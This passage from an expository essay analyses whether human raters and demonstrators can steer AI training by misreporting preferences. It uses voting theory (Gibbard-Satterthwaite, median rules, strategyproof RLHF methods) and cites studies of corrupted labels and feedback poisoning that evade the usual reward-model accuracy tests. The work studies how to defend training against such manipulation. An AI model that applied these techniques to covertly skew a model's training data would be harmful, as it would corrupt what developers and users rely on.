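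This suggests that a rater could manipulate a small panel without knowing exactly how the others will answer. But the networks had practised on many elections and learned from the results, which a rater usually cannot do. She may never find out how the others answered or how the model changed. She also judges only the comparisons she receives, so she may never get the chance to rank A below C. To use the semicolon trick, she would also have to know which useless features tend to occur with the one she wants.

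The person who hands out the comparisons may know much more than a rater does. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that someone who assigns items to raters based on their past judgments can steer the resulting model even when every rater is honest.

### How close ordinary data come to the worst case

Fickinger, Siththaranjan, Kleine Buening and their colleagues all argue from mathematical models and simulations, and none of them observed raters trying to steer a real model. There is better evidence that raters disagree enough to have a motive to try. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses, and found that these preferences often differed in direction as well as strength. Under standard RLHF, some of these people would have been worse off than with a model that chose at random.

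One of these people may not be able to change much alone. Holliday and colleagues note that a single voter almost never changes the result of an election with thousands of voters. If 3,000 raters prefer A and 2,000 prefer B, with the same rankings as in the earlier example, 501 of B's supporters have to bury A before B wins. They are about a tenth of all raters, and each lies in two of six comparisons, so only about 3% of all answers are false.

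*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that between a sixth and a third of all labels had to be corrupt before the signal in a reward model fell by half. A few liars are therefore unlikely to ruin a model in general, the way the single rater does in the semicolon example. But a strategic rater can lie only on the few questions she cares about, and if opinion on them is closely divided, a small share of false answers may be enough to change what the model learns. The paper also found that scores on the usual accuracy test for reward models barely changed as corruption increased, so a developer who relied on that test might not notice the false answers.

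Closely divided questions seem to be common. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A determined minority could plausibly change the verdict on such prompts too, although the other raters' inconsistency makes their answers harder to predict.

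Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that ratings from ordinary users can change what a model states as fact, not just its tone or style.

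## Can any training rule make honesty everyone's best choice?

A teacher can sometimes gain by lying when a developer averages demonstrations, pools comparisons or adds up separate reward estimates. There are too many other methods to test each one for this problem, since they can use different questions and combine the answers differently. Two results from economics make such testing unnecessary. The revelation principle lets us consider only rules under which people are asked what they want and do best by answering honestly, and a group of theorems from the 1970s shows how few of those rules there are.

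### Why it is enough to study truthful rules

The three users who wanted formality settings of 2, 3 and 7 reported 0, 0 and 10 to the averaging rule, which gave a setting of 3.33. Suppose the developer instead asks users what they really want, works out how they would have exaggerated, and averages the exaggerated numbers. Honest answers again produce 3.33, but now nobody can do better by lying. The user who wants 7 still gets 3.33 if she names any other number above 3.33, and gets a lower setting if she names one below it. The other two want a lower setting, but by lying they can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

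The same construction works for any training method that gives each person a best way to behave whatever the others do. The developer builds a new method in which each person reports her preferences and the system then takes the actions she would have taken under the old method. Lying doesn't help her, because the system then takes the actions that someone with the reported preferences would have taken, and she could have taken those actions herself under the old method without doing any better.

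The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with the first version of this principle, in 1973. Several researchers later extended it to methods in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. Honesty is then best for each person as long as the others are honest too. The Academy adds that economists find the best of these question-and-answer rules on paper and then look for a realistic institution with the same effect. They do not intend the rules themselves to describe real institutions.

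The principle is just as useful for proving that a result is impossible. If no truthful rule can achieve it, no arrangement of clicks, ratings and demonstrations can achieve it with strategic people either. But the principle doesn't improve the result, which is still 3.33 in the formality example. It also assumes that the developer keeps to the announced rule. If the developer used the honest answers to choose a setting of 4, the users would have a reason to exaggerate again.

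### How one person ends up deciding

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard studied what he called game forms, which list what each person can do and which outcome follows from each combination of actions, but not how much anyone likes the outcomes. He proved that only trivial game forms give every player a best strategy whatever their preferences are. Mark Satterthwaite independently reached the same result for voting and published it in 1975. In his version, as set out in Eichinger's *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow’s Conditions* (2009), a voting rule is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one voter always gets her favourite among the outcomes that can occur. This holds when at least three outcomes can occur, voters may rank them in any order, and chance plays no part.

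With only two possible outcomes, majority voting is strategyproof, because a rater who votes for the option she likes less can only help that option win. Now suppose two raters rank three answers, A, B and C, and a strategyproof rule picks the winner, with each answer winning for some pair of rankings.

If honesty is always each rater's best choice, an answer that both raters rank first must win. If both ranked A first and A lost, we could replace their rankings one at a time with a pair that makes A win. The rater whose replacement made A win truly ranks A first, so she could have gained by lying.

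Suppose the first rater ranks the options A, B, C and the second ranks them B, A, C. C cannot win, because the first rater could then get B by putting it first. Suppose A wins. A must still win if the second rater reports B, C, A instead. B cannot win, because the second rater would then have gained by changing her report, and C cannot win, because the first rater could again get B by putting it first. But if the second rater's true ranking is B, C, A, she likes A least, so she would gain from any report that changed the result. Since the rule makes honesty her best choice, no such report can exist. A therefore wins whenever the first rater reports A, B, C. The first rater can always report that ranking, so she must get A whenever it is her favourite.

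The same reasoning applies to B and C. If the first rater lacked this power over either answer, the second rater would have it over that answer, and they could not both get their way when their favourites differed. The first rater is therefore a dictator, though the second rater would have been if B had won instead of A at the start.

### What drawing lots adds

A developer could use chance to avoid a permanent dictator. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives two simple strategyproof examples, which Gibbard calls "unattractive". One draws a ballot from a hat and chooses the option ranked first on it. The other draws two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them.

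Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule that turns rankings into probabilities is a lottery over rules that either depend on only one person's ballot or limit the outcome to two fixed options. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, it must be a lottery over dictators. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978), he extended the main theorem from rankings to any finite set of strategies. The randomising model that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed is in effect a lottery over dictators when raters always pick the answer they prefer.

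If the dictator likes several options equally, a second person can choose among them without giving anyone a reason to lie. This could matter in practice, since raters probably have no view on many pairs of answers. But Gibbard points out that whenever nobody is indifferent between any options, the rule must still behave like one of his lotteries.

### From ballots to demonstrations

Gibbard's 1978 theorem applies to people teaching a delivery robot by demonstration, even though they don't rank every possible route, because it does not require strategies to be ballots. Fickinger and colleagues treat each possible demonstration as a strategy and each trip the robot might make as an outcome. There are finitely many of both when the number of places, actions and time steps is finite. If every teacher has a demonstration that is best whatever the others show, the learning method must be a lottery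 over methods, each of which either depends on only one teacher or chooses between two fixed trips.

This excludes feature matching and any other method that combines several people's demonstrations to choose among three or more trips. The theorem applies when teachers care only about what the robot does later. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues show that it still holds if teachers also care a little about the demonstration itself.

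The theorem applies when teachers care only about what the robot does later. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if teachers also care a little about the demonstration itself.

### What strategyproofness costs in RLHF

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the same theorems to RLHF by turning an election into an RLHF problem. They take a single prompt with several possible answers and give each answer its own feature, so a rater can rank the answers in any order. Each voter becomes a rater whose reward is 1 for her first choice, just under 1 for her second, and close to 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training rule for these raters would also be a strategyproof voting rule, so if it doesn't use chance, it must either let one rater dictate the result or always choose between the same two answers.

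A dictatorial rule and a rule limited to two fixed answers can both choose answers much worse than the best one. Suppose there are k raters, and the dictator likes answer A best and answer B almost as much, while everyone else likes B best and A least. The dictatorial rule chooses A, for a total reward of about 1, when B would have given nearly k. A rule limited to two fixed answers does even worse if nobody values either of them. In the worst case, a strategyproof rule therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare. It loses at least (k − 1)/k in average reward, on a scale where the best answer gives about 1. More data does not prevent these losses, which occur even if the developer knows every reported reward function exactly.

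Suppose ten raters each have a favourite answer worth 1 to them and 0 to the other nine, and a compromise answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. Picking a rater at random and using her favourite gives average welfare of 0.1, a ninth of the 0.9 that the compromise gives. This ratio approaches a tenth as the compromise's value approaches 1.

Other strategyproof lotteries do better in this example. The developer could pick a rater at random and toss a coin between her first and second choices. She would have no reason to lie about which two answers she likes best, and since the compromise is second on every list, average welfare would be 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues overlook rules of this kind in their proof for lotteries, because they consider only single-rater rules that pick the rater's favourite.

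The 1/k bound still holds, but showing this takes a harder case. Suppose each rater has 99 answers worth about 1 to her and nothing to anyone else, so the compromise is hundredth on every list. If a strategyproof lottery that treats all answers alike made a rater's hundredth choice more likely than one above it, she could gain by swapping the two in her report. The compromise therefore has at most a 1% chance of being chosen, and average welfare is at most about 0.11. A lottery that favoured certain answers in advance would do better if the compromise happened to be one of them, and worse if not.

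With k raters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/k of the total reward from the answer that is best for the group. If no reward is negative, picking a rater at random and using her favourite answer guarantees that much on average, because each rater has a 1/k chance of getting her favourite, which is worth at least as much to her as the group's best answer.

A strategyproof rule does so much worse than an ordinary rule in the ten-rater example even though lying would not have worked there under the ordinary rule. If the developer chose the answer with the highest total reward, the compromise would have 9 and each favourite 1. A rater who called the compromise worthless would only reduce its total to 8.1. A strategyproof rule cannot choose by total reward even here, because it must remove the incentive to lie in every case, including close contests where one false report would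 change the result.

### Rules that produce a full ranking

Gibbard and Satterthwaite considered rules that choose one option, but a reward model ranks every answer. The order below the top answer matters too, because training a language model on the scores changes the probability of every answer. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised version of RLHF, the higher an answer ranks, the larger the factor by which training multiplies its probability. A ranking could conceivably make honesty easier to achieve by giving everyone enough of what they want.

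Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, shows that it usually does not. The paper assumes that a voter prefers the final ranking to disagree with her own on as few pairs as possible. It requires a rule to treat all voters equally, and to put one option above another whenever every voter does. No strategyproof rule meets both requirements if there are

- at least five options and an even number of voters, or
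- four options and a number of voters divisible by four.

The Kemeny rule, a well-known method, chooses the ranking with the fewest total disagreements across all voters. Under this rule, a voter can get a result closer to her true ranking by lying. In one example, five voters rank options a, b, c and d, and the rule chooses d, a, b, c. One voter's true ranking is b, c, d, a, which disagrees with the result on four of the six pairs. If she swaps b and c on her ballot, the rule chooses c, d, a, b, which disagrees with her true ranking on only three.

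The proof needed a computer. For five options and two voters, a program wrote the requirements as a formula with over 59 million clauses, and a solver showed in less than a minute that the formula cannot be satisfied. An argument by hand extends the result from this case and a second one, with four options and four voters, to larger numbers of options and voters. The proof-checking program Isabelle verified the whole theorem.

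The theorem has exceptions. With three options, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably, and with four options, some rules meet every requirement for three or five voters. With at least five options and an odd number of voters (at least three), the impossibility still holds if the rule must also rank one option above another whenever all voters but one do. Hardly any developer with thousands of raters would want a rule that violated this condition, so dropping one rater to make the number odd is unlikely to help much.

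The result also depends on how raters judge a ranking. If they care only about which answer comes first, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies instead. Lederer leaves open whether some kind of preference between these two extremes would allow an attractive strategyproof rule.

### What the theorems leave open

Gibbard calls a rule manipulable if there is at least one logically possible situation in which someone gains by misrepresenting her preferences. The term covers rules that are rarely open to such manipulation as well as those that often are.

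In a small election, a voter can sometimes gain by lying, but not often. Three people each vote for one of three options, the option with the most votes wins, and a lottery breaks ties. Each voter's values for the three options add up to 1. She can gain by lying only if the other two vote for different options and neither picks her favourite. An honest vote then leads to a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for her second choice makes it win. She gains by lying if her second choice is worth more than 1/3 to her, which Fickinger and colleagues calculate is true for a third of all possible sets of values. But if the others vote at random, they split this way only two times in nine, so she can gain in about 7% of cases.

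Lederer uses the incentive ratio to measure how much a voter can gain by lying. This is the number of pairs of options on which she agrees with the result after her best lie, divided by the number after an honest vote. For the Borda count, which pooled RLHF approximates, the worst-case ratio is infinite with three or more options. This means only that a voter who would agree with the result on no pairs after voting honestly can get agreement on at least one by lying. Lederer also notes that a small gain may not be worth the effort of finding a useful lie.

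The theorems rule out a training method that is fair to everyone, sensitive to what they all want, and safe from strategic reports in every possible case. They do not address whether people find the lies available to them. They also do not show that manipulable rules produce bad results, as the ten-rater example makes clear.

Each of the theorems relies on assumptions that a designer may be able to drop:

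- **Any preferences are possible.** A user who wants a formality setting of 2 will not prefer 9 to 3, and this is why choosing the middle report is strategyproof.
- **Nobody pays or receives money.** A developer could charge a rater for the effect of her report on the others.
- **Reports are free.** A person who demonstrates a task while doing it for herself may lose more from a bad demonstration than she gains from misleading the robot.
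- **Honesty must be exactly optimal.** A developer may be content if no rater can gain more than a negligible amount.

Fickinger and colleagues doubt that restrictions on preferences help with demonstrations, because someone doing a real task may like two very different ways of doing it and dislike everything in between. The same is probably true of many written answers. A rater may prefer either a one-line reply or a thorough explanation to a medium-length answer.

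## Which rules come close to honesty without payments?

The impossibility theorems apply when people can have any preferences. If each person instead has one favourite point on a line, and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction, a simple rule makes honesty each person's best strategy.

### Taking the middle report

Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and the three users who want formality settings of 2, 3 and 7 have them. Suppose the developer uses the median of their reports, which is 3. The user who wants 7 gains nothing by reporting 10, because the median is still 3. She can change the result only by reporting a number below 3, which would lower the setting. The user who wants 2 can only raise the setting by misreporting, and the user who wants 3 already has her favourite. Working together doesn't help either. To lower the setting, a group would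 need a false report from someone who wants 3 or more, and a lower setting would be worse for her.

| Rule | Setting | Total distance | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, honest reports | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Average, after everyone exaggerates | 3.33 | 5.33 | 15.33 |
| Median | 3 | 5 | 17 |

The median minimizes total distance. Measured by squared distance, though, averaging does better here, even after everyone has exaggerated.

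Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) describes a family of alternatives. The developer adds fixed reports of his own before taking the median, and honesty remains best because nobody can influence the added numbers. With fixed reports at 3.33 and 6.67, the median of the five numbers is 3.33. Averaging exaggerated reports gave the same setting, but now the developer also learns what the users really want.

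In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) study how to estimate a population's average when each person wants the estimate to be close to their own number. They show that the median is not always the best truthful rule. When the population is symmetric, for example, other truthful rules have a smaller mean squared error.

### More than one setting

The median also works for several settings at once, as long as the developer can choose each one separately and people's wishes for one do not depend on the others. It can fail when they do. If the assistant also has a length setting, a user might want long answers when it is casual but short ones when it is stiff. If she expects other users to make it stiff, she does better to ask for short answers, even though her favourite combination is casual and long.

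Lying can also help when the available answers tie features together. Consider again the balanced answer, which scores 1/2 on both detail and warmth, and the dry answer, which scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. Three raters give these features the following weights:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second rater | 0.7 | 0 |
| Third rater | 0.7 | 1 |
| Median | 0.7 | 0.4 |

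Under the median weights, the balanced answer scores 0.55 and the dry answer 0.525, so the learner picks the balanced one. The first rater slightly prefers the dry answer (0.75 to 0.70). If she claims not to care about warmth, the median weight on warmth falls to 0 and the dry answer wins. She gains by denying that she likes warmth because here more warmth means less detail. If the developer could offer an answer with both maximum warmth and maximum detail, she would have no reason to lie.

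### A median rule for noisy comparisons

Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method for RLHF on the median, which they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. They assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that the developer can adjust each feature freely, so that any average level of detail, within fixed limits, can go with any average level of warmth. The method has four steps:

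1. The learner fits separate weights to each rater's comparisons. These are the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the weights that make her answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula.
2. Around each estimate it builds a confidence set, which contains all the weights that fit her answers reasonably well. More comparisons make this set smaller.
3. It picks one set of weights from each rater's confidence set and takes the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a set of candidate medians.
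4. It calculates the reward of each possible policy, or way of answering, under the candidate median that is worst for that policy. It then chooses the policy for which this worst case is best.

Honesty is nearly optimal because the method is close to a majority vote on each feature. If the learner had the exact weights that each rater reports, it would set a feature to its maximum when the median weight on it is positive and to its minimum when the median is negative, since it can adjust each feature freely. With an odd number of raters, the median has the sign that most of them report. A rater who likes detail can therefore only hurt herself by reporting that she dislikes it, and exaggerating how much she likes it doesn't change the outcome.

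Estimation errors bring back some incentive to exaggerate. A rater who gives a feature a weight of 0.1 picks the answer with one more unit of it about 52% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, she has a 27% chance of picking it fewer than 50 times, and the learner may then count her vote the wrong way. If she answers as if the weight were 3, this almost never happens. This exaggeration should not harm the group, because it only makes her true vote easier to identify. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their limit on lost welfare still holds when raters exaggerate in this way.

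### What the guarantees say

There are two main guarantees. One limits how much a rater can gain by lying. The other limits how far the average reward falls short of the best possible:

gain from lying ≤ c × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

lost welfare ≤ c × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + c × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters, n the number of comparisons each rater answers, and δ the chance that the bound fails. Each c is a constant that the paper does not calculate. The first term of the lost welfare comes from using the median of the raters' weights instead of their average, and the second comes from errors in estimating the weights.

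The factors κ and κ* measure gaps in the data. They are large if a rater seldom compared answers that differ in some important feature. κ* measures gaps in the data about the best policy, which is mainly what the learner needs to find a good one. Discouraging lies requires data about every policy a lie might produce, so κ measures gaps across all of them. A rater cannot influence either factor, since both depend on which answers she compared, not on which she preferred.

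The table assumes ten features, a 5% chance of failure, and a value of 1 for all constants and coverage factors. Its entries show only how the terms change, and a large entry means the bound guarantees nothing useful.

| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Gain from lying | Loss from using the median | Loss from estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 42 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.87 | 4.2 |
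| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0042 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0045 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.00045 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

Collecting 100 times as many comparisons from each rater cuts the possible gain from lying to a tenth. Adding raters reduces the loss from using the median, but the estimation term grows in proportion to their number. A developer who goes from 100 raters to 1,000 needs about 100 times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that term the same. The actual constants could also be large. They include a factor that is about 5 if the largest possible reward is 1, and 22 if it is 3. This factor grows with the largest possible reward because a rater who nearly always picks the same answer reveals little about how strongly she prefers it.

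The estimation term probably overstates the problem. Its factor of k remains even when all raters have identical tastes and one rater would be enough. It appears because the proof adds up the errors in all the raters' estimates. But for any one feature, the median cannot be off by more than the largest of those errors, so a tighter proof could probably replace k with a factor that depends on the number of features.

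The loss from using the median is a more serious problem, because it can persist however many raters there are. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that it vanishes as the number of raters grows, but their proof relies on a lemma that the median and the average always converge. That would be true if the weights followed something like a bell curve, but it is false for lopsided distributions like the following one. Suppose that when the chatbot that advises college applicants mentions the Pell Grant, 60 out of 100 users each lose 0.1 and the other 40 each gain 1. The group gains 34 from the mention, but the median user is against it, and adding more users with the same mix of tastes does not change this.

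Kleine Buening and colleagues published the method at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Their abstract reports mathematical proofs but no experiments.

### Voting on questions instead of features

Developers can rarely adjust every feature of an answer freely. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the need to do so by taking votes on separate questions, each with two possible answers.

They describe a model by its impact, a list of how much more of each feature it delivers than a coin toss between the two answers would. If α(z) is the difference in features between the two answers to question z, and p(z) is the probability that the model gives the first, then

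impact = average over all questions of α(z) × (p(z) − 1/2).

Suppose that in half of all questions one answer has an extra unit of detail, and the model gives that answer 90% of the time. These questions then add 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the model's impact on detail. Each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, so her benefit from the model is the same weighted sum of its impacts. Two models with the same impacts are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer individual questions differently.

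In the general test that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, a rule is strategyproof if it always gives each person the impact she likes best from a menu that depends only on what the others report. Her report only selects an item from that menu, so she does best by reporting truthfully. Such rules are hard to find because a single model has to give every person her favourite impact from her own menu. Nobody has an explicit list of all the rules that pass, even for lotteries over a few fixed options, so Wojtowicz and colleagues describe only one family of them.

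This family of rules is called voting by issues. For each question, the system works out from a person's weights which answer she would choose, and ignores how strongly she prefers it. A formula fixed in advance turns everyone's votes into the probability of each answer. An extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely, and a unanimous vote must make it certain. The formula can differ between questions, so a developer could use a simple majority for questions of tone but require three quarters of the votes before the model gives out medical doses. Nobody can gain by lying, because a person's benefit is a sum over questions, and her honest weights already produce the vote she wants on each one.

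The votes may lead to a combination of answers that no single set of weights would produce. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can still have the same impact, or come as close to it as the developer likes. So a developer who wanted to follow a randomly chosen rater on each question would not need to train a separate model for every rater.

### The cost of ignoring strength

Following a random rater belongs to this family because it picks each answer with probability equal to its share of the votes. It can give quite different results from majority voting. The table uses the earlier example of 100 college applicants, 40 of whom gain 1 each if the chatbot mentions the grant. It shows the group's total gain compared with a chatbot that mentions the grant half the time.

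| Rule | How often the chatbot mentions the grant | Gain if the other 60 lose 0.1 each | Gain if the other 60 lose 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | Always if they lose 0.1, never if they lose 1 | 17 | 10 |
| Majority vote | Never | −17 | 10 |
| Random rater | 40% of the time | −3.4 | 2 |

Neither voting rule distinguishes between the two cases, because the votes are the same in both. Following a random rater does less damage when the minority cares much more, but misses most of the possible gain when everyone cares equally.

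Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random-rater rule can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible gain over a coin toss. This doesn't contradict the 1/k guarantee for following a random rater, which applies only when rewards can't be negative, because a gain over a coin toss can be negative.

They also prove that the loss is small when people's weights are close to the group's average. They then measured the loss on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four, the random-rater rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people differed mostly in the strength of their preferences, not the direction. With the chatbot answers, both the rule and standard RLHF left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

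A developer could protect those people by maximising total reward subject to a limit on how much anyone may lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to do this, but such a rule depends on how strong people say their preferences are, so people can again gain by exaggerating.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule that aims to give each group influence in proportion to its size. The paper assumes that a group only wants the model to give its favourite answer as often as possible. Under that assumption, the group does best by naming its favourite honestly. It may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking, but the rule limits that gain.

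### Giving accurate raters more weight

If a developer trains a model over many rounds, he can also make a rater's future influence depend on her record. Hao and Duan (2024) propose this in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*. In each round, every rater sees the same pairs of answers and reports, for each pair, the probability that the first answer is better. The system trains on a weighted average of these reports. It then observes which answer customers actually preferred, and updates each rater's weight:

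new weight = old weight × (1 − α × her mean squared error).

A rater who wants to keep her weight should report what she believes. If she thinks the first answer has a 70% chance of being better and says so, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 100% to sound more certain, her expected squared error rises to 0.3.

The step size α is (2/3) × √(2 ln N / T), where N is the number of raters and T is the number of rounds. With 100 raters and 100 rounds, α is about 0.2. After the 100 rounds, a rater whose mean squared error is 0.1 in every round has about 65 times the weight of one whose error is 0.3.

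Hao and Duan measure regret, which is how much more squared error the system accumulates than the single most accurate rater would have. With fixed equal weights, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, because the system never gives more weight to the more accurate raters. With their rule it grows only with the square root of T, so a hundred times as many rounds cut the average regret per round to a tenth. Their simulations show the same pattern, but use randomly generated preferences and right answers, so they do not test how people would respond.

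Whether this rule makes people honest depends on what they want. Hao and Duan assume that a rater wants as much total weight as possible over all rounds. Then even the median fails, because raters compete to give the middle report and may all converge on a number that none of them believes. The users in the formality example cared about the setting, not about whose report determined it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues object that raters care about the trained model, not their influence on the estimates. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour her political party values her weight only because she can use it. If each round has 50 questions and α is 0.2, a completely false answer to one of them reduces her weight by at most 0.4%. In every round, she could lie on the one question about her party and answer the other 49 honestly. After 100 rounds, she would still have about two thirds of the weight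 she would have had by always being honest.

The rule also treats a rater's stated preference as a prediction of what customers want. Hao and Duan assume that each rater infers from her own preference what proportion of customers share it. A rater who knows her taste is unusual will keep more weight by predicting what most customers want than by reporting what she likes. This incentive is useful to a developer who wants to please the majority, but it gives minority preferences no influence.

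In a 2026 extension, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan apply the rule to questions with checkable answers. For example, a navigation app could ask drivers whether a road is congested and later check their reports against sensors in the pavement. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, don't allow this kind of check. They also give a version that needs only one worker's report per round, and they report better results than existing methods in fine-tuning experiments on real datasets.

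### Which assumptions fit language models?

Single-peaked preferences are plausible for a setting that users adjust directly, such as the typical length of an answer. The assumption that features can be adjusted independently is less plausible, because a model cannot make its answers both much more detailed and much shorter. Separate decisions, such as whether to mention a grant and whether to use metric units, come closer to meeting the conditions of the voting rules.

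Kleine Buening and colleagues and Wojtowicz and colleagues both assume that rewards are weighted sums of fixed, known features. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that their own guarantees are exact if the developer trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed representation, but only approximate if training also changes the representation. Missing features can also give raters a new reason to lie. Suppose a rater wants detailed legal advice but short recipes, and the learner has a single feature for detail. If she cares more about the legal advice, she does better by choosing long recipes too. The horror fan had to ignore comedies for the same reason, because the film service's categories were too crude.

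The voting rules also assume that the developer knows roughly which questions people will ask and that each question has two possible answers, but a chatbot can answer a prompt in countless ways. If raters vote between every pair of answers and the model always gives the overall winner, raters can again gain by burying a rival to the answer they prefer.

The Pessimistic Median's guarantee is also weak for a rater who answers only a hundred comparisons. A developer could get better estimates by pooling raters with similar tastes, but the members of each pool could then exaggerate their preferences to pull the shared estimate towards them.

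Hao and Duan's assumption about motives probably fits contractors who have no stake in how the model turns out and whose future work depends on their accuracy. Their method suits questions whose answers the developer can check later, such as whether code runs. It offers little protection on political topics, where raters have the strongest reasons to care about the result and no later event shows who was right.

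## When does a person's own stake keep her demonstrations honest?

A rater loses nothing by clicking on the worse of two answers, so any reason to be honest has to come from the training rule. Someone who demonstrates a task by doing it for herself is in a different position, because a false demonstration leaves her with a worse result. Fickinger and colleagues use this cost to get around Gibbard's theorem, which holds only if people care little or nothing about the demonstration itself. They write a teacher's objective as

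b × (reward from her own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot does later).

Here b is a weight, not the conflict of interest it stood for in the scheduling example. The weight is zero for someone who cares only about how the robot turns out. It rises with the number of demonstrations she gives and falls with the number of times the robot will act afterwards.

### How large the stake has to be

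Suppose a person makes one choice, the robot later makes one choice, and each is worth a whole number from 0 to M to her. The value of her own choice counts b times. If she demonstrates anything other than her best choice, she loses at least 1, counted b times, so at least b. The most she can gain from the robot's choice is M. If b is greater than M, a false demonstration therefore always leaves her worse off, whatever rule the robot uses to learn from it.

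When rewards are not whole numbers, a person may lose less than 1 by lying. Fickinger and colleagues let γ be the smallest amount by which anyone's best choice beats a worse one, and the threshold becomes M/γ. If M is 1 and γ is 0.1, her own choice has to matter more than ten times as much to her as the robot's.

Fickinger and colleagues state both thresholds for demonstrations with many steps, but they give no proof, and the thresholds are too low in that case. M limits the reward from a single step, but the robot can gain her that much at every step. For example, with two steps and M = 1, b = 1.5 is above their threshold. If an honest demonstration is worth 2 to her and a false one 1, she loses 1.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.5 by lying. But if the robot would respond to the honest demonstration with a trip worth 0 and to the false one with a trip worth 2, she gains 2 by lying. With T steps and whole-number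 rewards, b has to exceed T × M. With other rewards, b has to exceed the most she could gain from the robot's whole trip, divided by the least she could lose by demonstrating a trip that is not her best.

Even then, a person with two equally good routes can still choose between them strategically, since neither costs her anything.

No stake keeps her demonstrations completely honest if she can exaggerate by as little as she likes. The woman training the delivery robot wanted a back-street share of 0.6, and she demonstrated 0.8 because her partner had demonstrated 0.4. Suppose she now has to make the delivery herself, her loss from any trip is the squared distance from her ideal, and she gives her own trip b times the weight of the robot's. Her best demonstration is then 0.6 + 0.2/(1 + 4b). She exaggerates by 0.2 when b is 0, by 0.04 when it is 1, and by 0.005 when it is 10. She never stops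 completely, because a tiny departure from her ideal adds almost nothing to her loss, but the robot's error soon becomes negligible. The error shrinks faster in a large group. If 99 other teachers show 0.4 on average and b is 1, she exaggerates by only about 0.002.

In their simulated grid, Fickinger and colleagues found that the strategic teacher became honest once b was above 100, and that the group's total reward then rose significantly. The program measured the robot's effect on her by squared differences in feature totals, which can be very large over a long trip, so the figure does not mean that her own trip has to matter a hundred times as much as the robot's.

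### When the vote is also lunch

Fickinger and colleagues also calculate how much a stake helps when it is too small to rule out lying. They use the earlier vote among three people with three options, which we can picture as coworkers ordering lunch. An assistant sees what each person orders today, and tomorrow it orders the most popular dish for everyone, breaking ties at random. One coworker values the dishes at u1, u2 and u3, in descending order, and these values add up to 1.

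As before, she can gain by lying only when one colleague orders her second choice and the other orders her third. Honesty then leads to a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average, so if she were only voting, she would lie whenever u2 was above 1/3.

But she also has to eat what she orders today. With b = 1, her two options are worth

honest order: u1 + 1/3

second choice: u2 + u2

so lying pays only if 2u2 is greater than u1 + 1/3. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would lie in a free vote, but here she gets 0.83 from honesty and 0.80 from lying. Someone with values of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13 would still lie, for 0.84 instead of 0.78.

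If all possible sets of values are equally likely, the share of people who might lie is a ratio of areas. Plotted as points, the sets of values fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The values of people who might lie fill a smaller triangle, which shares the last two corners. Its third corner is at (2/3, 1/3, 0) in a free vote and at (5/9, 4/9, 0) when b is 1. These points are 1/3 and 1/9 of the way from (1/2, 1/2, 0) to (1, 0, 0), so the smaller triangle covers 1/3 of the whole in a free vote and 1/9 when b is 1. Fickinger and colleagues wrote in their earlier paper that the stake removes the incentive to lie for 1/9 of all sets of values, but it removes the incentive for 2/9 and leaves it in place for 1/9.

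The same calculation works for any b, and gives a share of 1/(6b + 3).

| b | Lying can pay if | Share of all sets of values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | u2 > 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2u2 > u1 + 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 6u2 > 5u1 + 1/3 | 1/33 |
| 10 | 11u2 > 10u1 + 1/3 | 1/63 |

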